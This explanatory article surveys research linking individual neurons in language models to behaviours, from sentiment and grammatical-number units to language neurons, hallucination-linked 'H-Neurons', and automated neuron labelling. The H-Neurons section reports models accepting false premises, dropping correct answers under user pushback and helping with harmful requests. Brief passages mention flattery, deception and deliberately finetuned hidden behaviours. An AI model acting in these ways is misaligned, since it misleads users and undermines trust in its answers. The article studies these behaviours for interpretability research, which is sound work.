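# Linking neurons to behaviour in language models: what the matches show and what they explain

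## What is a neuron in a language model, and what would it mean for one to match a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by repeatedly using these probabilities to pick what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes down the rules the model follows, and the people who trained it can't tell how it works just by looking at the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find out.

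One of the oldest approaches to interpreting language models is to look at single units inside the network, called neurons, and ask what each one does. Researchers usually report a finding as "this is the Arabic neuron" or "this is the sentiment neuron". Each such statement combines at least five claims, and some can be true of a neuron while the rest are false.

### From tokens to logits

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds it on, so for every token there is a running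 sum, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it this way:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The result is that token's logit. A final step converts the logits to probabilities using an exponential function, so raising one token's logit by 1, with the others fixed, multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

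### What a neuron computes

Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, uses it for any single entry of a layer's output, including the output of attention layers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for the hidden units in the middle of the MLP. Each of these units outputs one number per token, called its activation. Most of the recent argument is about neurons in this narrower sense. Even Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 442,368 of them, with 12,288 in each of its 36 layers.

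In older designs a neuron is very simple. Write x for the residual stream at the current token (after a rescaling step), w_in for the neuron's input weights and b for a constant. Then

a = ReLU(w_in · x + b)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its output vector, a direction that training has fixed. An input score of 3 gives an activation of 3, and an input score of −3 gives nothing at all. Such a neuron can push the stream along w or stay silent. It can't push the other way.

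Llama, OLMo, Qwen and most other current open models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights:

g = w_gate · x  and  u = w_in · x

a = SiLU(g) × u

Again the neuron adds a × w. SiLU(g) is g multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(−g)), a factor that runs from 0 to 1. For large positive g the factor is close to 1 and SiLU(g) is nearly g itself; for large negative g it is close to 0. (Google's Gemma models use a slightly different curve with much the same shape.) Some numbers:

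| g | u | SiLU(g) | activation a | what the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 5.7 × w |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 | the opposite vector, equally strong |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 | almost nothing |

g acts as a gate that determines whether the neuron has much effect, and u determines the sign of its activation. When the gate is open, the neuron adds its output vector w in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Subtracting w raises the logit of every token whose stored vector points away from w. For example, suppose the dot product of w with the stored vector for "John" is −0.5. An activation of −5.7 then raises the logit of "John" by about 2.85, which multiplies its odds by roughly 17.

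This is why researchers now often treat the two signs of a gated neuron's activation, its poles, as separate units. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives an example from a small Gemma model. One neuron in layer 18 reaches +2.76 on program code full of comparison and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence containing "wasn't until 1817". It promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" at the positive pole, and promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait" at the negative pole. Someone who looked only at its strongest positive activations would miss what it does at the negative pole, which is arguably the stronger of the two.

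Other neurons act at one pole only. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its gate opens only when u is negative, so it acts only by subtracting w. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that flipping the signs of both w_in and w leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so which pole counts as "positive" is an accident of training. It does matter, however, whether a figure counts poles or neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in one Qwen model have one main job, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs at opposite poles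 counts as two successes.

Strong activations are the natural place to start, but some weak ones also matter, so the last row of the table needs a caveat. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a closed gate always means a small activation relative to u. Rounding that activation to zero would be a mistake for one neuron that Gerstner and Schütze found in OLMo-7B. On tokens such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, its gate value is slightly negative, and the resulting small negative activation reinforces "again". *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports something similar for a group it calls Wasserstein neurons. Flipping the sign of their negative outputs, with the size unchanged, harmed the model more than removing those outputs. At the other end of the curve, *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) found that trained gated models get worse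 when experimenters suppress the response to large positive g.

### One unit per concept, or many?

These formulas don't require a neuron to represent anything a person would recognise. A network could give each concept its own unit, or it could represent each concept as a pattern over many units, with every unit taking part in many patterns. Neuroscientists half-jokingly call the extreme case of the first scheme a grandmother cell, a single cell that fires only when a person recognises their grandmother. Patterns can represent far more concepts with the same number of units. Ten on-off units can mark only ten concepts if each concept gets its own unit, but they have 1,024 possible on-off patterns. However, patterns interfere with each other when several concepts are present at once.

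Arora and colleagues credit Paul Smolensky with the point, made in 1986, that the concepts a network computes with need not correspond to its individual neurons. According to Mueller and colleagues, David Rumelhart and coauthors published the training algorithm that made multilayer networks practical in the same year, and checked what their small networks had learned by labelling the rule each unit encoded.

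Distributed coding, in which a concept is represented across several neurons, can mislead someone studying a single neuron. Suppose "Arabic" corresponds to 0.6 of neuron 1 plus 0.8 of neuron 2. Neuron 1 will reliably activate more on Arabic text, and an experimenter may well report it as the Arabic neuron. But it will also activate more for every other concept it helps represent, and it contributes less to "Arabic" than neuron 2 does. Superposition, the hypothesis that a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, is the modern form of this concern.

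There is still a reason to expect more from neurons than from arbitrary directions. A nonlinear function such as ReLU or SiLU is applied to each neuron separately, so the architecture singles out the neurons as a "privileged basis", which it does not do for individual entries of the residual stream. Whether training makes use of this basis is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, directions that combine many neurons explain the network better than single neurons do and are easier for people to interpret. AlexNet has plain ReLU units and no residual stream, so this result may not hold for a gated language model.

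### Five claims in one label

"This is the Arabic neuron" could mean that the text is nearly always Arabic when the neuron is active (specificity), or that the neuron is nearly always active when the text is Arabic (sensitivity). Statisticians would call these precision and recall. It could also mean that what the neuron adds to the stream fits the label, for instance by raising the logits of Arabic characters. Or it could mean that the model stops writing Arabic if an experimenter ablates the neuron by holding its activation at zero or at its average (necessity), or that forcing the activation up makes the model write Arabic where it otherwise wouldn't (sufficiency).

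The following three neurons are invented. The sample has 10,000 tokens, 100 of them in Arabic text. Without intervention, the model continues Arabic prompts in Arabic 99% of the time and never answers English prompts in Arabic.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which it is active | 20 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Of these, tokens in Arabic text | 19 | 98 | 95 |
| Specificity | 95% | 9.8% | 95% |
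| Sensitivity | 19% | 98% | 95% |
| Output raises logits of Arabic characters | yes | yes | no |
| Arabic prompts continued in Arabic after ablation | 99% | 40% | 99% |
| English prompts answered in Arabic when forced up | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Neuron A might be active only on quotations from the Quran. Forcing its activation up is a very effective way to make the model write Arabic, but removing it has no effect, because other neurons do the same job. Neuron B is active on any non-Latin script. The model needs it to write Arabic, but forcing it up is as likely to produce Russian or Hebrew. Neuron C detects Arabic very well, but the model uses its output for something else, such as punctuation. A researcher who judged each neuron by the passages on which it is most active would name A and C as Arabic neurons and miss B, the only one of the three that the model needs.

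Even the two simplest figures depend on the experimenter's choices as well as on the neuron. The experimenter has to decide how large an activation counts as "active". Specificity also depends on the sample. If half of the 10,000 tokens were Arabic, neuron B's specificity would be about 91% instead of 9.8%, even though its behaviour had not changed.

Specificity and sensitivity are correlational and can be measured by observation alone, whereas necessity and sufficiency are causal, so testing them requires an intervention. Mueller and colleagues base the distinction on the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation, in which an event E depends on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. The first condition is close to sufficiency and the second to necessity. In practice, researchers measure the indirect effect, which is a score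 for the model's output with the neuron at its natural value minus the same score with the neuron set to another value. Suppose the prompt is "The parents", and the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 4.0. Ablating one neuron reduces the difference to 3.5. The neuron has an indirect effect of 0.5, so it contributes to the model's preference for "are", but it isn't necessary, because "are" still has a much higher logit without it.

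Results like that are common and hard to interpret. If ten neurons do the same job, ablating any one of them changes little, so a small effect doesn't show that a neuron has no role. Shone and Dunlap report that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The effect also depends on the replacement value. Zero is the simpler choice, but the neuron may seldom take that value in that setting, in which case some of the damage comes from using an unusual value.

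Tests of sufficiency have a different weakness. They show what a neuron's output direction w can do when forced, but not when, or whether, the neuron does it unaided. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an anonymous website, tested every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B by pushing the residual stream along that neuron's output vector, first up and then down, and asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. But the added vector was between half and one and a quarter times as long as a typical residual-stream vector, which is an enormous contribution for one neuron out of 442,368. The test also bypasses the gate completely. Its results therefore don't show that Qwen has a smallpox neuron in any of the other four senses.

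### Two senses of "behaviour"

In much of this research, a behaviour is a pattern in the model's next-token predictions. Subject–verb agreement is a standard example, which Arora and colleagues score as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Continuing Arabic text with more Arabic characters is a behaviour of the same kind. Such behaviours can be scored exactly, with a single pass through the model per trial, and the path from a neuron's output vector to the logits is short.

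When people worry about how an AI system behaves, they usually have in mind lasting tendencies, such as flattering users, deceiving them or refusing reasonable requests. These tendencies show up over whole conversations and across prompts with few words in common, and someone has to judge whether a given reply is an instance. A single logit also can't settle what the model is responding to. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. The cause inside the model could be something like a concept of toxicity, or it could be the mere mention of a demographic group, which often accompanies toxic text. Both causes would produce the same refusals on many test prompts, but different behaviour on new ones.

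Much of the evidence linking neurons to behaviour concerns the next token. Showing that a neuron contributes to a broader tendency always takes further argument. A neuron that raises the logit of "brilliant" after "Your essay is" may also do so when the essay is brilliant. To call it a flattery neuron, researchers would have to show that it is active when the praise is undeserved and that the model gives a more honest verdict without it. One exception to this focus on the next token is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which studies models that researchers deliberately finetuned to have hidden behaviours. It looks for the neurons responsible by comparing each one with its counterpart in the original model.

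## Which neurons have been tied to a behaviour, and on what evidence?

The first well-known cases come from recurrent networks, the standard language models before the transformer. A recurrent network reads text one step at a time and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers, called units, as its memory. These units aren't MLP neurons, so the results don't apply directly to transformers, but people looking for neurons in transformers still use much the same methods.

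### Sentiment and grammatical number in recurrent networks

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next character of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for which reviews were favourable. They then fitted a simple classifier to the units' final values to classify reviews as positive or negative. They penalised the total size of the classifier's weights, which pushes most weights to zero, and found that one unit had an unusually large weight. On film reviews from the website IMDB, that unit's values fell into two clumps, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. A single cut-off between the clumps classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised that to only 92.88%.

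They then held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. At +1 the network produced praise, and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, though some included lines like "Great little item". This is evidence that the unit is sufficient to set the tone of a whole review, which is close to a behaviour in the everyday sense.

The gap between 92.30% and 92.88% would be small even if a few hundred other units jointly carried the same information as the sentiment unit. It therefore doesn't establish Radford and colleagues' conclusion that nearly everything the network retained about sentiment was in that one unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found such redundancy. Removing the sentiment unit from a classifier's inputs barely hurt its performance and sometimes improved it, and 100 randomly chosen units did better than the sentiment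 unit alone. This experiment doesn't show how the network's own writing would change without the unit, so whether the unit is necessary for that writing is still open.

In transformers, researchers moved from looking for a sentiment neuron to looking for a sentiment direction. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* finds that, across a range of models, one direction in activation space captures most of the information about sentiment, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Intervening on that direction changes the models' answers. A direction can involve many neurons, so this finding links sentiment to the models' activations without tying it to a single neuron.

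Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, worked the other way round, starting with ablation. Their behaviour was a narrow one: whether a network trained on Wikipedia prefers "greets" or "greet" after "the boy near the cars". They set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and counted how often the correct verb form still got the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Only two units mattered much:

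| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boy greets… | 100% | little change | little change |

The network relies on unit 776 to keep track of a plural subject across an intervening noun, and on unit 988 for a singular one. It needs neither when the subject is next to the verb. Other units also encode grammatical number, but they follow the most recent noun. This is good enough for short sentences but gives the wrong number for "the boy near the cars".

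The evidence for these two units is unusually complete. Both store the number when the subject appears, hold it through "near the cars", and release it when the verb is due. Their output weights have opposite signs for singular and plural verbs, as expected from their labels. The key findings appeared again in networks trained from other random starting points. A follow-up by Lakretz and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), describes "syntax units" whose activity tracks sentence structure and could signal when the number units should store and release the number. But the tests didn't include forcing unit 776 on to see whether "the boy" then takes "greet", which would have shown whether the unit's activity is enough to produce a plural verb. They also used sentences built from a small stock of nouns and verbs, so they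 can't rule out that the units also respond to quite different things in ordinary text.

### Languages, confidence and recurring neurons in transformers

The French neuron is the best-known case from the early work on transformers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers that used only a few neurons, and then only one. To find language neurons, they averaged each neuron's activation over passages from the European Parliament's proceedings and looked for the neuron that best separated one language from the rest. They also checked activations token by token, because an average can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns.

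They then ablated the French neuron and measured the model's loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Removing the neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Loss on other languages barely changed. If the loss on French started at 3, an 8% rise would make the probability of the correct token about 21% lower on (geometric) average, and a 0.2% rise would make it about 0.6% lower. The small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one about 524,000, so many more neurons could contribute to predicting French in the large model. Ablation can therefore give much weaker evidence that a neuron is necessary in a large model than in a small one, even when the neuron's label fits equally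 well.

The label doesn't fit perfectly, either, because the neuron is also active on French names and other words strongly associated with France in text that isn't French. Gurnee and colleagues add that proving a neuron monosemantic is difficult, because a rare second use may be hidden somewhere in billions of tokens. In their test set, the activity of another neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from other text almost perfectly. But in raw counts, titles made up less than half of the tokens on which it was active, and the rest were section headings. The test set missed this because it compared titles with random tokens, which are seldom part of a heading.

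Later work on languages moved from single neurons to groups. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron is active in each of several languages, and how concentrated those frequencies are. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Chinese tokens and on 2.5% of tokens in each of four other languages. Dividing each frequency by their total gives shares of 0.8 for Chinese and 0.05 for each other language. The entropy of these shares, which is minus the sum of each share times its natural logarithm, is 0.78, compared with 1.61 for a neuron that is active equally often in all five languages. Low entropy marks a neuron as language-specific, but it doesn't show how often the neuron is active. A neuron active on 0.4% of Chinese tokens and 0.025% of tokens in each other language would also score 0.78, although it is inactive on nearly all Chinese tokens.

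Tang and colleagues badly damaged the model's ability to understand and write a language by deactivating the neurons for it, and they could also steer which language the model answered in. These results show necessity and sufficiency only for the group, not for individual neurons. Other results suggest that the groups are less stable than the name "language-specific neurons" implies. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) found that related languages such as Spanish and French share more of their neurons, and that a version of Llama adapted to Chinese had notably few language-specific neurons. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) raised a more practical objection, that these neurons don't help a model use a skill learned in one language when working in another. Being able to steer which language a model answers in evidently doesn't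 let researchers control how well it works in that language.

All these studies began with a concept and looked for neurons to match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) instead looked for neurons that recur across five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that differed only in their random starting weights. It compared the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other copies. Most of these had clear interpretations, which is some evidence that the labels don't just reflect the researchers' own judgement. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which retrained five such models and followed them through training, found that over 80% of universal neurons stay universal from one checkpoint to the next. Ablating them clearly worsens the models' predictions,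 which shows that they are important to the model in general, but not that they are needed for a particular behaviour.

Some of the recurring neurons change how confident the model is and aren't tied to any topic. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes two kinds. Entropy neurons add a vector that has almost no direct effect on any token's logit but makes the residual stream vector longer. The model rescales the stream to a standard length before computing logits, so everything else in the stream shrinks. If the two leading tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first is favoured by about 7.4 to 1. Halving both logits reduces the odds to about 2.7 to 1 without changing the ranking. Token frequency neurons shift the prediction towards or away from the general frequency distribution of tokens, which is roughly what a model predicts when it has little other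 information.

Stolfo and colleagues tested both a neuron's effect and the route by which it acts. They ablated the neuron, then ablated it again with the supposed route blocked, and checked how much of the effect disappeared. This matters because anyone who looked only for tokens that an entropy neuron promotes would conclude that it does nothing.

### Neurons associated with false answers

By late 2025, researchers were applying these methods to tendencies that people worry about. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that ablating the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakens a model's expression of an emotion, and that ablating more, up to 128 per layer, adds little. However, it measures that expression by how far the residual stream points along an "emotion direction", not by what the model wrote.

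The most discussed case concerns hallucination, the habit language models have of giving false answers that sound plausible. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that distinguish such answers from true ones in six models. They asked each model quiz questions from a collection called TriviaQA, ten times per question, and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong, 1,000 of each. This removes lucky guesses and slips. Then they measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model was writing the answer itself:

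share = length of (activation × output vector) ÷ length of the layer's whole MLP output

This measure is a length, which is never negative, so it treats a neuron's two poles alike. A penalised classifier, like the one in the sentiment study, then picked out the neurons whose shares best predicted a false answer. It had to distinguish false answers from true ones and from surrounding words such as "The answer is", so being active on every answer wasn't enough for a neuron to be picked. The H-Neurons are those with positive weights, about 160 of Mistral-7B's 458,752 neurons and about nine in Llama-3.1-8B.

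They then tested the classifiers on new answers, half of them true and half false. The following figures are for three of the six models, with the score for an equal number of random neurons in brackets:

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
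| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |

One of the invented things is a medicine called "volor pri octacap", so any confident answer about it is false. H-Neurons clearly outperform random neurons except in Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where they do worse than chance. A few dozen randomly chosen neurons can also score well above 50%, so the difference between true and false answers is reflected in neurons throughout the network.

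To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 and measured four behaviours: accepting a false premise (as in a question about cats' feathers), following a misleading passage, abandoning a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right", and helping with harmful requests. All four generally became more common as the factor rose, by about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. In Gemma-3-4B, however, abandoning correct answers first became more common and then less so. They interpret H-Neurons as encoding "over-compliance", a tendency to give people what they seem to want, which includes making up answers.

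The causal evidence is for compliance, while the detection evidence is for false answers, and only the interpretation connects them. In FaithEval, the one of the four measures that uses misleading passages, following the passage is the correct response, but Gao and colleagues count it as over-compliance. They also chose how many neurons to keep partly by how well the model still did on TriviaQA with those neurons suppressed. That makes sense for finding neurons a model can safely lose, but it made suppression unlikely to do much damage on such questions.

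Two studies directly tested the neurons' effect on accuracy and found very little. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) switched the neurons off in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. Tripling their activations had no larger effect. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) switched off nine neurons in Gemma-3-4B, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. If these neurons caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. Cavus and colleagues count the drop as support for causal control because it is statistically significant. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large.

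Neither result quite refutes the original, because Cavus and colleagues selected fewer neurons than Gao and colleagues did, and Vaddi and Vaddi's version of the contribution measure keeps the activation's sign. But very little evidence currently supports the claim that these neurons control whether a model tells the truth.

The detection results are better supported, within limits. Both follow-ups measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance. Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers in six domains and got an average of 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains. One classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, meaning it usually scored true answers higher than false ones. Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer, with a classifier trained on TriviaQA reaching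 0.868 on biomedical questions.

The two findings are probably compatible. The biomedical questions are still short factual questions, like those in TriviaQA. Vaddi and Vaddi's domains include judging the tone of financial news, spotting security flaws in code and making moral judgements, where a wrong answer isn't much like inventing a fact. The neurons don't seem to signal wrong answers in general.

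It is also unclear which neurons should count as tied to the behaviour. When two neurons are active on nearly the same tokens, the classifier gains nothing by giving weight to both, so it keeps whichever fits the current sample slightly better. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of their 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron left out. When they redrew the training sample and repeated the selection, only 45% to 69% of the neurons chosen in either run were chosen in both. No neuron was selected on all three of their question sets, but neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected on two of them and in a medical version of the model. They propose ablating it alone as a next step.

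For short factual questions, a handful of neurons provides a useful but imperfect signal that an answer is false, though many other small sets of neurons would work about as well. Researchers have raised similar doubts about claims that "knowledge neurons" store single facts.

### Why a model said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In 2024, many chatbots that could do fairly hard mathematics got this comparison wrong. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, looked for the reason in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It started with one wrong answer and looked for the neurons that had contributed to it, an approach also used in the 2026 work on neuron circuits. In every case above, researchers instead picked a behaviour or a property first and searched for neurons that matched it across many texts.

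To interpret the result, Transluce needed to know what each neuron normally responds to. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, October 2024) provided machine-written descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the model, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. A companion tool ranks neurons by their influence on an answer, groups them by description and lets the user switch off a whole group. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the influential groups included neurons described as responding to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. When neurons of these kinds were switched off, the model answered correctly.

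The explanation makes some sense. Chapter 9, verse 11 comes after chapter 9, verse 8, and 11 September comes after 8 September, so if the model treats "9.11" partly as a verse or a date, it could judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. This explanation is more useful than most neuron labels because it suggests which other comparisons the model will get wrong. It should make mistakes on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, but not on pairs like 9.2 and 9.7, where the verse order and the decimal order agree.

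But this explanation depends heavily on the neuron descriptions. Choi and colleagues wrote them from the passages on which each neuron is most active. They warn that the neurons with the most influence on an answer are often active at lower levels, where the description may not apply. A neuron that is most active on "Genesis 9:11" could respond more weakly to any pair of whole numbers with a punctuation mark between them, including dates, section numbers and software versions. In that case, the model is treating the digits after the point as a whole number, not using an association with scripture, and Bible verses are only the clearest examples of the pattern in the data.

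Switching the neurons off would help whether they respond to the number format or only to the Bible, so the corrected answer doesn't show which explanation is right. Testing the model on software versions might, because version 9.11 is newer than version 9.8. Switching the neurons off should make the model worse at comparing versions if they respond to the format, and make no difference if they respond only to the Bible. A single corrected answer is also weak evidence that the neurons are necessary for the error, because the question has only two possible answers and almost any disturbance has a fair chance of turning a wrong one into a right one. An improvement across many pairs of numbers, compared with the effect of switching off other neurons, would be much stronger evidence.

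### The cases compared

The table compares the cases on the five kinds of evidence. A dash means that none of the results above is relevant to that kind of evidence. The universal neurons have no row because Gurnee and colleagues chose them for recurring across models, not for matching a behaviour.

| Case | Specificity | Sensitivity | Output fits the label | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
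| Sentiment unit | high, on reviews | high, on reviews | – | – | yes |
| Number units | – | high, in test sentences | yes | yes, for distant subjects | – |
| French neuron | high, with exceptions | high | – | slight in large models | – |
| Language-specific neurons | high, by selection | – | – | yes, as a group | for the choice of language |
| Confidence neurons | – | – | yes, mostly indirectly | some | – |
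| H-Neurons | moderate, on factual questions | moderate, on factual questions | – | little or none | for compliance, not for false answers |
| Neurons behind "9.11" | – | – | – | for this answer | – |

No case has all five. The check most often missing is whether the neuron's output fits its label, followed by evidence of sufficiency. That's a little surprising, since a first look at the output requires only the model's weights and no text. It can't catch everything, as the entropy neurons show, but it can reveal uses that the label leaves out. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues ran this check on neurons that are active on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raised the logits of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lower-case ones, as one would expect before a new sentence. But they also raised the logits of "amazon" and "wordpress", so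 they seem to help with writing web addresses too.

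## How are neurons labelled, and how good are the labels?

The proposed link between Bible verses and the 9.11 error is only as reliable as the neurons' descriptions, which a language model wrote. People can also write descriptions, but they are slow. The expert who labelled neurons for Choi and colleagues took about 3.6 minutes for each one. At that rate, one person would need more than 25 years of full-time work to describe both poles of every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

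### Describe, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the job. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, label all 307,200 MLP neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Most later work follows the same four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the passages with the highest activations.
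2. Show some of these passages, with the activations marked, to a person or a language model (the explainer), who writes a short description such as "days of the week".
3. Give a language model (the simulator) the description and some new passages, but not the activations, and have it predict the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the label's score.

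The simulator's prediction is the average of the possible values, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives a 70% probability to 10 and a 30% probability to 0, the prediction is 7.

In the following invented example, the new passage is "She left on Friday morning", and two labels compete:

| Token | True activation | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "days and times of day" |
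|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| morning | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The correlation is a fraction based on how far each entry is from its column's average. The numerator is the sum, over all tokens, of the true difference times the predicted difference. The denominator is the square root of (sum of squared true differences × sum of squared predicted differences). For "days of the week" this gives 60 ÷ √(62 × 80), or 0.85. The other label scores 0.99. A perfect match would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations would score about 0. Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because the correlation depends only on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale.

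A score of 0.85 is very good by the standards of this research, even though the label "days of the week" misses "morning", which activates the neuron more than half as strongly as "Friday" does.

The labels in Bills and colleagues' data had an average score of only 0.15, and just over 1,000 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of the work. GPT-4's labels were worse than people's, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, notes that people's labels scored poorly too. It adds that scores fell in later layers and that the automatic labels tended to be too broad.

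A low score can mean either that no short phrase describes what the neuron does or that the explainer missed the pattern, and both seem to have happened. OpenAI reports many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't understand, and it raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the labels. So 0.15 is a poor estimate of how interpretable GPT-2's neurons are.

### Training the explainer and the simulator

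Choi and colleagues got much higher scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly by writing many labels for each neuron and keeping the best. For one neuron in the last layer, a single attempt could easily have produced a poor label. Among five candidates for its positive pole, "mentions of stability, reliability" and so on scored 0.08, one about capital letters such as A and B scored 0.28, and one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

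They first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 labels for each pole of 2,000 neurons, then trained it to produce the winning label directly. The trained explainer wrote 25 candidates for each pole of every neuron in the model, and a small Llama model, trained as a simulator, chose among them. The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

To compare these labels with a person's, Choi and colleagues took 100 neurons and let a human expert see the scores and revise. The machine's labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. With an untrained simulator in place of the trained one, the same labels averaged 0.38 and 0.34. The machine's labels scored higher with both simulators, but a large part of the 0.61 comes from the simulator and not from the labels. The difference between 0.61 and Bills and colleagues' 0.15 therefore doesn't show that labels became four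 times as good. Even the 0.38 isn't directly comparable with the 0.15, because it comes from a different model and different text. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator can learn links between a label's wording and the activations that no human reader would see, so a label could score better while being less informative to people.

People often use these labels in a form that nobody has scored. Transluce's tool, for instance, gives each group of neurons a title. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which uses the tool to study moral reasoning, points out that this title is a generated summary of the neurons' descriptions, and that no one tests it against any neuron's activations.

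### What the strongest examples leave out

Choi and colleagues scored each label on the 20 passages with the highest activations and five random ones. A label can therefore score well without covering what the neuron responds to more weakly, which remains uncertain for the "Bible" neurons. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already scored labels for learned features across the whole range of activations, but top examples are still the usual choice because they are easy to collect and often show a clear pattern.

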